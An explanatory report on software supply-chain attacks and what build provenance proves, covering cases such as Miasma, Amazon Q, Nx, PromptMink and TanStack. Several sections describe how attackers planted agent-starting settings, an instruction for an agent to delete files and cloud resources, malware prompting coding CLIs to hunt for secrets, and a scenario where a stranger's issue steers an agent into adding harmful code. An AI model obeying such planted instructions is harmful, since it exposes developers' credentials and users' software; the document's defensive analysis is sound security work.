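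The misled reviewer in GitInject is the hardest case to describe as an old flaw that agents have made easier to exploit. The attacker steals no credential and runs no command, and the only sign of success is a missing review comment. Restricting the agent's tools, repairing the cache and revoking a token all have no effect on the attack. GitInject did not test Copilot code review, whose approval Ines could choose to count at Pocketdate. If a planted file could mislead that reviewer too, a flawed change could get the one approval it needs while every job in the pipeline worked as intended.

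## Agents on developers' machines

The agents in Cline's pipeline and in GitInject's tests ran on GitHub's machines with the permissions of one job. An agent on a developer's computer usually pushes with the developer's login, so its pushes look like the developer's and can go to any repository the developer can write to.

Suppose Rafal also runs a coding agent on his laptop. His login can write to Pocketdate, to his employer's private code and to two other libraries he helps with. If he opens the agent to tidy up one of those libraries, it could also push to all the others and publish a release of Pocketdate.

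Two-factor login would not interrupt this. Florescu explains in *The Bot That Never Was* (2026) that the second factor protects sign-in, but GitHub does not require it when a program pushes with a token, because automation could not work otherwise. The agent's own confirmation prompts help only if they appear, and AWS acknowledges in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that two of Amazon's coding tools could run some commands without asking the developer.

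Attackers have reached local agents by planting settings in repositories, tampering with software that can start an agent, and publishing harmful packages for agents to install. In the best-known cases, the agent started a program, searched for files or helped to add a package. No published account shows a local agent pushing a malicious release by itself.

### Settings that start a program

Many coding tools read settings from the project they open, and those settings can include a command that runs immediately. Developers use these commands to set up projects. On 3 June 2026, Miasma, a worm descended from Shai-Hulud, used this feature to spread malware.

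SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a malicious commit that changed six files. One contained the malware, and the security company found that the other five existed only to start it. Each worked through a different tool:

- Claude Code and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, would run it at the start of a session.
- Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, would show its agent a written instruction to run it.
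- VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, would run it when someone opened the folder, with no agent involved.
- npm would run it when someone ran the project's tests.

Only the Cursor file was a prompt injection. Claude Code and Gemini CLI run the command before the model makes any decision, so a model that refuses hostile instructions would not have helped.

SafeDep first wrote that the malware would run without the developer doing anything further. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* adds that most such tools first ask, only once, whether to trust the folder, and that developers click through without reading. The question is also hard to answer well. Rafal would be right to hesitate over a stranger's project, but he would trust a fresh copy of Pocketdate even if a worm had changed it overnight.

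Amazon's coding assistant had a related flaw. Commands in a project's settings could run automatically once the user had trusted the project, according to *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* reports that an attacker could have used this to steal a developer's cloud credentials. AWS has fixed the flaw.

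Once running, Miasma searched the computer for credentials, including those for GitHub and npm, and uploaded them to public repositories. It then used any GitHub token it found to push itself into other repositories. The malware did this itself, and the agent played no part after starting it. SafeDep and Florescu explain how the trap worked, but neither names a developer whose agent started Miasma, so the number of people caught this way can't be determined from their accounts.

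SafeDep found the planted settings in 123 repositories belonging to dozens of accounts. It calls this a minimum, because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch. *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories. SafeDep's list also includes some Microsoft repositories, so the two figures can't be added together.

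### Five repositories in 49 seconds

The developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu maintains mantine-datatable, a component for showing tables on web pages. It gets about 371,000 downloads a month. Late on 3 June, Miasma pushed the same commit to its repository and four of his others within 49 seconds. The commit falsely named GitHub's own automation as its author.

The next morning Florescu found an email saying that his password had changed, and discovered that GitHub had suspended his account. He suspects that GitHub changed the password to contain the attack, but he can't check because he can't see the security log without access to the account. When he published his write-up of the attack on 6 June, GitHub had answered him once and the malware was still in all five repositories.

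Florescu doesn't know which credential the attacker used. His only workflow could not have made the commits because it had no write access to the repository. SafeDep also thinks a script with a stolen personal token is the most likely explanation, though it has not confirmed this. One possibility Florescu considers is a flaw in GitHub's browser-based editor that exposed a token for every repository a user could reach. A researcher had made the flaw public the day before. Another possibility is an earlier infection. He had wiped both of his laptops weeks before as a precaution, but that would not have cancelled any tokens already copied from them.

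Old credentials seem to have caused the breach of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. Constantin reports that the attacker reused credentials from an earlier compromise, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, blames a failure to change them.

No malicious release of Florescu's packages followed. The malware could publish to npm if it found a working token, but his had expired. The commit message also included an instruction to skip GitHub workflows, probably to avoid attracting attention. This would have kept the push from starting an automatic release, but an attacker who wanted one could leave the instruction out.

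SafeDep, citing the security company StepSecurity, reports that Miasma compromised more than 50 of another maintainer's npm packages at the same time as the repositories. These were most of the 57 npm packages the worm hit that day. SafeDep also matched the malware with a sample from the Red Hat packages that an attacker had published through a counterfeit release workflow.

Pocketdate has no registry token to expire, so a GitHub token copied from Rafal's laptop would have been enough to publish a release.

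### A tampered version of Amazon Q

Amazon Q is Amazon's coding assistant, and many developers use it through an extension for VS Code. In July 2025, someone added code to the extension that told an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The attacker told 404 Media, which broke the story, that the attack had required only a pull request to the extension's public repository. AWS later explained that its build service, CodeBuild, automatically ran code from outsiders' pull requests on a machine whose memory held an access token for the repository. According to AWS (2025), the attacker extracted that token. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) adds that the token's permissions were too broad, which let the attacker use it to commit code.

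Amazon itself released the attacker's code to the extension's users. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* quotes the attacker as saying that they sent the pull request in late June and inserted the code on 13 July, and that Amazon released it on 17 July. AWS confirms that the commit was automatically included in version 1.84.0. The attacker could therefore reach users with push access alone, without stealing a publishing password.

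The agent never carried out the instruction. AWS says the malicious code failed to execute because of a syntax error. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, says the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. These statements are probably compatible. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* explains that the added code used the wrong command to start Amazon Q's command-line agent, so the extension could run the attacker's code without the agent receiving the instruction.

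AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The attacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage, which is plausible. The faulty command would have started the agent without confirmation prompts, on machines where developers were often logged in to GitHub and cloud services. With a working command and a different instruction, the agent could have pushed changes to the users' projects. The actual instruction was only to delete things, and nobody has reported a further release resulting from it.

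### Nx and the agents already installed

A month later, malware did succeed in using agents. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several packages from Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects that is installed about six million times a week. The malicious versions stayed on npm for four hours.

The attacker got in without using AI. *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem (Strumpflohner, 2025), explains that one of the project's workflows ran commands hidden in the title of an outsider's pull request. The attacker used that workflow's token to start Nx's publishing workflow on a branch with altered code, which stole the project's npm token. Rules protected the main branch from direct changes by the first workflow, according to the advisory reproduced by OSV, but they did not stop the attacker from starting the publishing workflow.

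When someone installed a malicious version, the malware collected tokens from the computer. It also looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q command-line tools and prompted any it found to list files that might contain secrets. The malware then used the victim's logged-in GitHub command-line tool to upload everything to a new public repository under the victim's account. The agents only searched for files and did not push code or publish packages.

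The agents weren't very good at searching either. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* analysed data from more than a thousand victims, about half of whom had at least one of the AI tools. Claude refused the request almost a quarter of the time, and Gemini's default restriction to the current project's folder blocked almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases the agent looked only in Nx's own folder and listed harmless files. Overall, the AI search produced stolen data in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets, whereas the attack as a whole exposed more than 2,000.

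Wiz concluded that the attackers in both the Amazon Q and Nx incidents would have done better to write ordinary code in advance, because they could have tested it. It suspects that they used AI mainly for the novelty. But both attacks date from summer 2025, and agents have become much more capable since. A similar search would probably find more today, unless the agent refused.

The attackers did far more harm with the stolen logins than through the agents. They used victims' GitHub tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts. One organisation had over 700 repositories exposed. These figures give some idea of how much an agent can reach with a developer's login, although in this case people used the logins directly.

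The attack could also have led to more malicious releases. Almost 100 of the stolen npm tokens still worked when Wiz published its analysis, and an attacker with a token that allowed publishing could have released new versions of the victim's packages. Wiz warned of further attacks but did not report any releases made with the stolen tokens.

The Nx team wrote that its critical mistake was letting anyone with access to the repository publish to npm. It switched to trusted publishing and now requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. It also requires approval before workflows run on any outside contributor's changes.

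### A harmful package in a commit by Claude

An attacker doesn't need to tamper with an agent or its settings if the agent will install malware as part of its normal work. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a case found by the security company ReversingLabs. On 28 February 2026, a commit to openpaw-graveyard, an open-source program that trades cryptocurrency, added a package called @solana-launchpad/sdk. The commit listed Claude Opus as a co-author.

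The package offered real cryptocurrency functions and contained no malicious code. But it depended on a second package, described as a data validator, that stole passwords, keys and wallet credentials from the computer it ran on. The event-stream attack worked in much the same way. ReversingLabs calls the malware PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea.

The bait was separate from the malware, so the attackers could keep using the bait after someone discovered the malware. On 7 October 2025, npm removed an earlier version of the harmful package. The attackers published the same code under a new name the same day, then updated the bait to use it. ReversingLabs counted 60 packages and more than 300 versions in the campaign over seven months.

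Pezo suggests that AI agents may have been the intended victims. The packages came with long, boastful documentation that seemed written to match what an agent might search for. ReversingLabs found a second case, in which a bot on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote that it had used the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency. But two cases are too few to support Pezo's claim that the packages fooled agents more often than people, and a human programmer in a hurry might have chosen the package for the same reasons.

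Claude's role is also less certain than the article's title implies. A co-author line is good evidence that Claude helped with the commit, but it doesn't show whether Claude or a person chose the package, or who pushed the commit. There is no sign that the attackers controlled Claude or gave it instructions through the repository. If Claude chose the package, it was deceived about what it was installing.

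The commit could put malware into a published product because openpaw-graveyard is itself an npm package. Anyone who installed a version with the new dependency would also have received the malware. Pezo says that the published package uses the malicious one and that this put users' wallets at risk, but does not say which release first included it or how many people installed it.

The developer's own computer was at risk before any release, because an agent normally installs a package to test its work. Later versions of PromptMink also copied whole projects and gave the attackers a way to log in to the infected machine. From there they could have used the developer's GitHub login to push to other repositories, although Pezo doesn't report that they did.

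ReversingLabs recommends connecting agents to a database of known malicious packages, and shows Gemini advising against the bait package after consulting the company's own database. A database would help with packages that someone has already identified, but the attackers kept replacing theirs.

If Rafal's local agent added such a package to Pocketdate, the pull request might show only one new line in the list of dependencies. The harmful package would not appear there, because it is a dependency of the bait package. Rafal could read every changed line, approve the pull request and publish the next version without seeing the harmful package's name.

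## Malicious releases from a project's own pipeline

The intruders at Cline and Nx stole an npm token in order to publish. An attacker who can get code into a release workflow doesn't need to steal one, because the workflow is already authorized to publish.

On 11 May 2026 an attacker used TanStack's own pipeline to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. According to *Postmortem: TanStack npm supply-chain compromise* (Linsley, 2026), which the project published the same day, the attacker did not use a maintainer's password or an npm token.

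### Two harmless merges

The attack began that morning with a pull request from an outsider. TanStack's main checks didn't run on it because no maintainer gave the required approval. Another workflow, which measured how a change would affect the size of the libraries, needed no approval. It ran the outsider's code, which left tampered files in the repository's build cache. Two minutes later, the outsider removed all the changes from the pull request and closed it.

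The tampered files sat in the cache for nearly eight hours. At 19:15 UTC a maintainer merged a small fix by another contributor. In this repository, a merge into the main branch starts the release workflow, which loaded the tampered files from the cache. Malicious code in those files took the job's identity token and used it to upload packages to npm. About a minute after the first merge, the same maintainer merged another small fix, which started a second run with the same result. Each of the 42 packages received two malicious versions.

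One workflow could do this much damage because TanStack publishes many packages from a single repository. Developers warned that a compromised workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages*. TanStack later checked all 295 of its packages and found no others affected.

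Both fixes were genuine and neither contained the malicious code, so the maintainer could not have prevented the attack by reading them more carefully. As with xz, the published packages contained code that a reader of the main branch would not have found.

### The weaknesses and their repairs

Linsley identifies three weaknesses and writes that the attack needed all of them. GitLab's advisory on the attack describes all three as known classes of vulnerability, and Linsley notes that the attacker reused published research.

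The size check used the pull_request_target event, which gives a workflow the repository's own privileges even when an outsider starts it. The workflow's author had seen this danger and put the outsiders' code in a separate job with read-only permissions, but the read-only restriction did not apply to the cache.

TanStack rewrote the workflow that evening and later stopped using the event. On 18 June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard step for fetching code to block the most common ways of loading an outsider's code in such a workflow. GitHub warned that the change did not cover workflows that fetch the code in other ways or start from other events, such as comments.

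Cline's pipeline, like TanStack's, shared a cache with the release workflow. TanStack emptied the caches of all its repositories and switched to a more cautious caching step, the German technology site heise reports in *After cyberattacks*. GitHub's own fix, described in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), followed on 26 June. It would have stopped the attack on TanStack by preventing the size check from saving the tampered files to the cache.

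TanStack's release job ran the project's tests and had permission to request an identity token, so code that ran during the build could get the token. Linsley complains that trusted publishing includes no review of individual releases once a project has set it up. He suggests either going back to short-lived npm tokens with a manual review, or checking that each release came from the expected step of the workflow. SLSA recommends build services that prevent the build from accessing the signing identity.

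GitHub's two June changes do not address this last weakness. A separate upload job like Pocketdate's would have kept the token away from the tests, but the build job would still have loaded the tampered cache.

TanStack also pinned every ready-made step in its workflows to an exact version, required second factors that resist phishing, and began scanning its workflows for security flaws. Only core maintainers can now change workflow files. The team discussed whether to stop accepting pull requests from outsiders, but heise reports that the team agreed on this proposal least. Many maintainers start as outside contributors, and a ban might put off future ones.

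### Failed runs that published packages

GitHub marked both release runs as failed. The malicious code had broken TanStack's tests, so the workflow skipped its normal publishing step. But the code uploaded the packages itself, eight seconds before the first run ended and six seconds before the second did. A maintainer who glanced at the list of runs could reasonably have assumed that nothing had been published.

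According to SLSA, an alert for packages that appear during a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes, but the standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the run succeeded. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders.

Linsley's account of the discovery is not quite consistent. In the summary, Linsley credits a StepSecurity researcher with detecting the malicious versions within 20 minutes. In the timeline, a different researcher opens a public issue at about 19:50, half an hour after the first upload. The two researchers may have found the attack independently.

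A maintainer replied at about 20:00. Ten minutes later he removed everyone else's permission to push, in case the attacker had broken into a colleague's computer. At 21:30 the team traced the attack to the size check and the cache.

TanStack could not withdraw most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that other packages depend on. The team could only mark them as deprecated and ask npm to delete them, which Linsley says adds hours of delay. SLSA's estimate that an alert on failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours looks too high, because the alert would have come at most half an hour before the public report, and TanStack would still have had to wait for npm.

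Linsley thinks the project was lucky that the tests broke. If they hadn't broken, the packages would have looked more normal, and the attacker might have gone on publishing unnoticed for hours.

### What happened to the people who installed it

The malware collected credentials, including those for GitHub, npm and cloud services, from each computer that installed it. It then looked for other npm packages that the victim maintained and published infected versions of them. According to SLSA, it spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath.

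The attackers called their campaign Mini Shai-Hulud, after the 2025 worm. heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* cites the security company Socket, which dates the campaign to 29 April 2026 and suspects a group known as TeamPCP. The campaign had already hit packages related to the business software company SAP. Related attacks continued into the autumn, and Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) describes another malicious npm release in October.

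Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, used TanStack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) dates the first malicious code on the company's build machines to 19:21, within about a minute of the first upload. That was too soon for any alert at TanStack to have reached Grafana first.

Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. On 14 May the attacker made a commit through a bot account, grafana-delivery-bot, and about six hours later began copying the company's repositories. Grafana's security team found out on 16 May, when it learned of a ransom demand, which the company did not pay.

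Grafana found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. It also says that nobody altered its code, although its timeline includes malicious changes that staff found and reverted. Mandiant, the security company Grafana hired to check its findings, stated more precisely that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories that supply its users.

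The clean-up took much longer than the attack. Grafana froze all non-critical code changes for eight days, audited 280 GitHub applications and scanned 1,200 repositories. Each repository had to switch to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions before it could leave the freeze.

Other companies also lost credentials or code. At OpenAI, the malware reached two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal repositories, according to Abhishek Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had compromised its customer data or published software. The security company CrowdSec was still dealing with the consequences months later. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub Repositories* (2026) reports that someone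 copied the repositories using a former employee's account and a GitHub token linked to the attack.

### A release that any GitHub user could start

OpenAPI React Query Codegen generates some of the code that web applications need to communicate with servers. Developers download it about 671,000 times a month. On 28 August 2026, an outsider used its release workflow to publish ten malicious versions.

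The workflow ran when someone pushed a version tag, as Pocketdate's does. It could also publish a test version of a proposed change if someone requested one in a comment on the pull request. Varun Sharma (2026) explains in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* that it didn't check who made the request. Any GitHub user could therefore run their own code in a job with permission to request an identity token.

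The comment feature was only for test versions, but npm's trusted publishing did not distinguish them from ordinary releases. Eight of the ten malicious versions had ordinary version numbers, so npm could deliver them as routine updates. Cline's token for nightly builds could also publish ordinary releases.

The build ran on GitHub's machines as usual, but with code from the attacker's fork. The attacker did not alter the project's repository or its workflow file. All ten versions had valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

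According to the timeline in SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026), the first malicious version appeared just after 20:00 UTC, and Charlie Eriksen reported the attack publicly 18 minutes later. Within a minute of that report, the attacker began uploading five more versions. The maintainer removed the comment feature at 22:50, and the malicious versions were gone from npm by about 23:11.

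An alert on failed runs would probably not have helped this time, because Sharma found that the attacker's runs successfully reached their publishing steps. GitHub's June change to the fetching step did not help either, because a comment had started the workflow. npm's October rule against identity tokens for such workflows has since closed this route.

SafeDep links the attack to Mini Shai-Hulud because the malware resembles the tools used in earlier attacks. The resemblance is weaker evidence of who was responsible, since attackers copy each other's tools.

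### A stolen account and a rewritten workflow

On 9 September 2026, someone used a maintainer's account to publish malware in dforge-mcp, an MCP server (a program that connects AI systems to other software). The security company CloudSEK investigated the malware and named it GHAPPIER. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises CloudSEK's report.

The attacker had the account for 105 minutes and could push to the main branch. They changed the release workflow so that any push to that branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later they changed it again to let it publish with nobody present. Their first release broke the package's installation. The next one worked, and npm offered it as the newest version for almost 36 minutes.

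In this case, the attacker changed both the repository's contents and the workflow. The build then ran the altered workflow, and the provenance record correctly named the attacker's commit. CloudSEK found no flaw in GitHub or npm that the attacker exploited, and described each step as "an authorised action taken with a stolen key". It could not establish how the attacker got in, but suspects that malware infected a developer's computer.

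GHAPPIER ran when someone started the program, not when they installed it, so npm's new block on installation scripts would not have stopped it. CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. It links the malware to a wider campaign called PolinRider, which other researchers attribute to North Korea, but its own check did not confirm that attribution.

CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the events that start a release workflow. At dforge-mcp, such an alert would have given the maintainers 14 minutes' warning before the workflow could publish unattended. Requiring an administrator to approve these changes would be stronger, unless the stolen account belongs to the administrator.

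### The three attacks compared

| | TanStack | OpenAPI React Query Codegen | dforge-mcp (GHAPPIER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | An outsider's pull request | An outsider's pull request and comment | A maintainer's account |
| Did the attacker use a project member's credential? | No | No | Yes |
| What the attacker changed | The build cache | The code that the build job ran | The repository's contents and the release workflow |
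| What started the release | Two harmless merges by a maintainer | The outsider's comment | A push to the main branch |
| Malicious versions | 84, across 42 packages | 10 | 2, one of them broken |
| Time from first upload to public report | About 30 minutes | 18 minutes | Unclear; CloudSEK published its report 11 days later |

The malware's size may partly explain why researchers found two of these attacks so quickly. TanStack's malicious versions each included an extra file of about 2.3 megabytes, and OpenAPI React Query Codegen grew from 232 kilobytes to 6.4 megabytes. GHAPPIER's loader, by contrast, was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. When CloudSEK published its report, someone had already withdrawn the bad version, but there was no warning from the maintainer or in the main vulnerability databases.

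### What a coding agent would change

None of these attacks needed a coding agent. The TanStack attacker put the name "claude" on a commit, but Linsley found that the identity was fabricated. Each attacker published malicious releases by controlling the pipeline's inputs, whether those were cached files, an outsider's code or the workflow file.

Banning agents would not have protected TanStack or OpenAPI React Query Codegen, because the attackers got in as outsiders. An agent with write access would also have made little difference. If an agent had merged the same small fix at TanStack instead of the maintainer, the same malicious release would have followed without anyone steering the agent.

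Write access mattered more at dforge-mcp and at AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) reports that in July an attacker exploited a vulnerable AsyncAPI workflow to steal a bot's token, then inserted malware into one source file in each of several packages. The project's normal release workflows published the infected packages with valid provenance. The attacker released a preliminary version first and a stable one 24 minutes later.

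AsyncAPI's bot is the closest parallel to Pocketdate's agent, since both have credentials that let them change a repository that publishes automatically. But anyone who holds a stolen token can use it, while an agent might refuse a harmful request, as some models did in the GitInject tests. If an agent obeyed, the maintainers would have no theft to detect, because the agent would be using its own credential from its usual place.

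The fixes also affect an agent differently from an outsider. GitHub's June changes restrict workflows that people without write access can start, so they add no limits on Pocketdate's agent, which has write access. TanStack's rule on workflow files would restrict the agent unless Ines and Rafal counted it as a core maintainer.

In an emergency, the agent is one more account to shut off. TanStack's maintainer removed his colleagues' push access about 20 minutes after the public report. If Ines removed Rafal's access but forgot the agent's, the agent could keep merging approved changes and pushing tags while she looked for the cause. Even with a security team working on Grafana's response, the attacker was able to use a bot's account three days later.

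## What build provenance proves and what it leaves out

The 84 malicious packages from TanStack's pipeline stole credentials, but all of them came with valid provenance, as did the malicious releases of OpenAPI React Query Codegen and AsyncAPI. TanStack's records accurately listed the repository, workflow and branch that a user checking them would expect.

npm documents its provenance records in detail, so suppose that Ines and Rafal also publish a JavaScript edition of Pocketdate there, from the same repository and with the same workflow, release.yml.

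### Making and signing the record

Before npm had provenance, most package pages linked to a source repository, but nobody verified the link and it didn't point to a specific commit, according to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023). Maintainers who signed packages usually used their own key. The signature showed that the key's owner had produced the package, but not which source code it came from, and an attacker could steal the key.

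With provenance, the workflow run signs instead of the maintainer. It uses Sigstore, a set of public services that issue short-lived certificates for signing software. When someone tags version 2.4.1 of Pocketdate, the upload job does the following:

1. It calculates the package file's digest, a long string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. It puts the digest in a statement, along with the repository, the commit and the workflow.
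2. It creates a pair of keys for this one release: a private key to sign with, and a public key that lets others check the signature.
3. It sends the public key to Sigstore with an identity token from GitHub. Sigstore verifies the token and returns a certificate that links the key to this workflow run.
4. It signs the statement, adds it to Sigstore's public log and deletes the keys.
5. It sends the package, the signed statement and the certificate to npm.

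The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but people can check the record years later because the log shows that the job signed the statement before the certificate expired. The log is designed so that others can detect any later change to an entry.

GitHub's announcement includes a sample record. A simplified one for Pocketdate would look like this:

| Entry | Value for this release |
|---|---|
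| Package | pocketdate, version 2.4.1 |
| Digest | Calculated from the contents of the package file |
| Source | Pocketdate's repository, with the permanent numbers of the repository and its owner |
| Commit | The ID of the tagged commit |
| Tag | v2.4.1 |
| Workflow | release.yml, as it stood at that commit |
| Event | A push |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted runner |
| Run | A number that leads to the run's page on GitHub |

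GitHub's sample provenance has no entry for the person or agent who pushed the tag, wrote the commit or approved it, although the run's page names the account that pushed. The sample lists only one input, the source code at one commit, and leaves out the build tools, the packages that the build downloaded and any files it took from a cache.

### Checking the record

npm checks the record before it accepts the package. According to *Details on npm provenance*, a technical summary, the run must have used a public repository and a cloud-hosted runner, and the package's name, version and digest must match the statement. npm also compares the statement with the certificate, because code running in the build could falsify the statement but not the certificate, whose details come from GitHub's identity token. npm then signs a statement of its own, confirming that it accepted this version.

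A user sees a green tick beside the version number. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that clicking it brings up links to the source commit, the workflow file, the run and the log entry. If the commit or repository has disappeared, npm shows an error because users can no longer trace the package to its source. GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023) adds that this can happen when an owner deletes a repository or makes it private. An npm command checks the records of all the packages a project has installed.

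npm's guide also says that users can confirm that "an authorized user published a package". With trusted publishing, this means only that npm accepted the workflow's identity token. A release that Pocketdate's agent started would pass this check, and so would one from an attacker who had stolen the token during the run.

A valid signature also doesn't show that the package came from the right place, since anyone can publish a package with valid provenance from their own repository. Users have to decide beforehand what the provenance record should contain. SLSA recommends checking at least the builder, the source repository and any settings that someone outside the build platform could have chosen against those expectations. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* shows how to do this with the cosign tool. The user enters the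 CI provider and repository they expect, and can also specify the workflow.

### SLSA's build levels

SLSA grades the protection behind a record. SLSA's *Build*, a short guide to the grades, lists four:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a record of how the project built the package. This helps people catch mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit, but the record is "trivial to bypass or forge".
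- **Level 2** requires a hosted build platform that creates and signs the record. Users can then detect tampering after the build.
- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform that also protects against tampering during the build.

Level 3 adds two main protections to level 2. One build must not be able to influence another, even within the same project, so a build can't plant files in a cache for a later build to use. A project's own build steps must also be unable to reach the secret used to sign the record. *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a talk for the software security organisation OWASP, gives a practical test for level 3: an attacker who fully controls a build job should not be able to produce a record that users would trust.

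The malicious packages in the TanStack attack had provenance with valid signatures, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Several reports described it as level 3, which SLSA has since corrected. Level 3 rules out both the cache tampering and the theft of the identity token, and SLSA concludes that a platform meeting the level 3 requirements would have prevented the attack.

The mistake is easy to make because the record identifies the builder but has no entry for a level. Under SLSA's specification, whoever checks a record keeps a list of the builders they trust and the highest level they accept from each, then looks up the level there. Two users could therefore assign different levels to the same record.

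Projects on GitHub can reach level 3 by using a shared workflow for the build instead of writing their own. According to SLSA, users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow. Ines and Rafal would gain little if they kept that workflow in a repository where their agent could edit it. GitHub's June change to the build cache doesn't raise npm's provenance to level 3, because code in the build can still access the signing identity.

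Even level 3 depends on the build platform being trustworthy. SLSA's separate Build Environment track is meant to let people check the platform's own components.

### Four ways to release the same fix

Suppose version 2.4.1 of Pocketdate came about in one of four ways. In each, Rafal approved and merged the change, and a tag on the merged commit started release.yml.

| What happened | What the record shows | Is it true? | Can a user tell it from Ines's ordinary fix? |
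|---|---|---|---|
| Ines wrote the fix | Pocketdate's repository, release.yml, the tag, Ines's commit and the file's digest | Yes | This is the ordinary fix |
| The agent wrote the fix | The same, with the agent's commit | Yes | Not from the record; the commit's page may name the agent |
| A stranger's issue led the agent to add harmful code to the fix | The same, with the agent's commit | Yes | Only by reading the code and recognising the harm |
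| Ines wrote the fix, but foreign code altered the package during the build | Ines's commit and the altered file's digest | Yes, but the file contains code that isn't in the commit | Not from the record; comparing the file with the source or with a clean rebuild may reveal it |

The record does little to help users avoid code written by agents. They can follow its link to the commit and look for the agent's account, but if the agent used Rafal's login, the commit will show Rafal's name.

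When an attacker steers the agent, the provenance record is as accurate as it would be for a legitimate fix. The harmful lines are at least in the public repository, where somebody may eventually read them, whereas the code that activated xz's backdoor was only in the release archive. But Rafal has already read and approved the lines, and most users will never look at them.

SLSA's advice on comparing records with expectations assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish to the registry but can't write to the source repository. It isn't designed for this attack, because someone who steers Pocketdate's agent can write to the repository.

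If foreign code alters the package during the build, the value of level 3 depends on how the code got in. Level 3 would stop an attacker who used another build to plant the code in the cache, but not harmful code in a build tool that release.yml downloads, because fetching that tool is part of the build. Pocketdate's separate upload job would then sign the altered file. SLSA doesn't yet address dependencies such as build tools directly, and suggests that projects apply the same checks to each of them separately.

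Users could detect a release built from an unmerged commit. If the agent tagged a version on its own unreviewed branch, the provenance record would correctly identify a commit outside the main branch. SLSA recommends that verifiers reject such a package when they expect releases from the main branch. Pocketdate's users can see the repository's history, so they can check the record against it.

### Four claims about a release

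When people say that a package "has provenance", they may mean that the file came from a particular build run, that the run used only declared inputs, that the change passed the required review, or that someone intended the change. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Provenance gives its strongest evidence about where a file came from. The digest identifies the file, the signature covers the digest, and the certificate links the signature to the run. That doesn't prove the project's normal build steps made the file. SLSA notes that a build can copy in a finished file from elsewhere and present it as its own output. At level 2, an attacker who steals the identity token can also sign a file of their choice, as happened at TanStack. It is safest to treat a level 2 record as evidence that someone or something able to act as this run signed this file.

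Provenance is weaker evidence that a build used only declared inputs. SLSA provenance is meant to list the packages and tools that a build used, but completeness is "best effort" even at level 3. Level 3 supports the narrower claim that no other build interfered and that the record includes every setting an outsider could choose. Ideas for a possible SLSA level 4 include listing all dependencies and preventing builds from using anything undeclared. For now, a user who wants better evidence can rebuild the package and compare the results.

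A build record doesn't show whether the change passed review. For Pocketdate, a user can follow the commit to its pull request and see Rafal's approval, but has to trust that branch protection was on for the main branch at the time. Source attestations, signed records of how a commit entered a repository, can include this information.

No signature can prove that someone intended the change. Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, observes that provenance does not show whether the person who published a package was "in control of their own actions". The same question applies to an agent and to the person who reviews its work. Rafal's approval is the best available evidence of intent, but in the case of the steered agent it would be misleading, because he meant to approve a leap-year fix and didn't notice the other changes. The threats that SLSA lists as outside its scope include attackers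 who trick reviewers and reviewers who approve changes without reading them.

### Provenance and four past attacks

npm had no provenance at the time of event-stream, and the reconstruction of xz below is also hypothetical. Cline and TanStack are real tests.

| Attack | What provenance showed or could have shown | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| event-stream (2018) | An accurate record for event-stream itself; for flatmap-stream, a missing record or a mismatch with its public source | Yes, if users had checked dependencies too |
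| xz (2024) | A missing record, or one for an archive built from the repository without the altered script | Yes, unless Tan had committed the script |
| Cline (2026) | No record for the unauthorised release | Yes, as a warning |
| TanStack (2026) | Valid records with the correct repository, workflow and branch | No |

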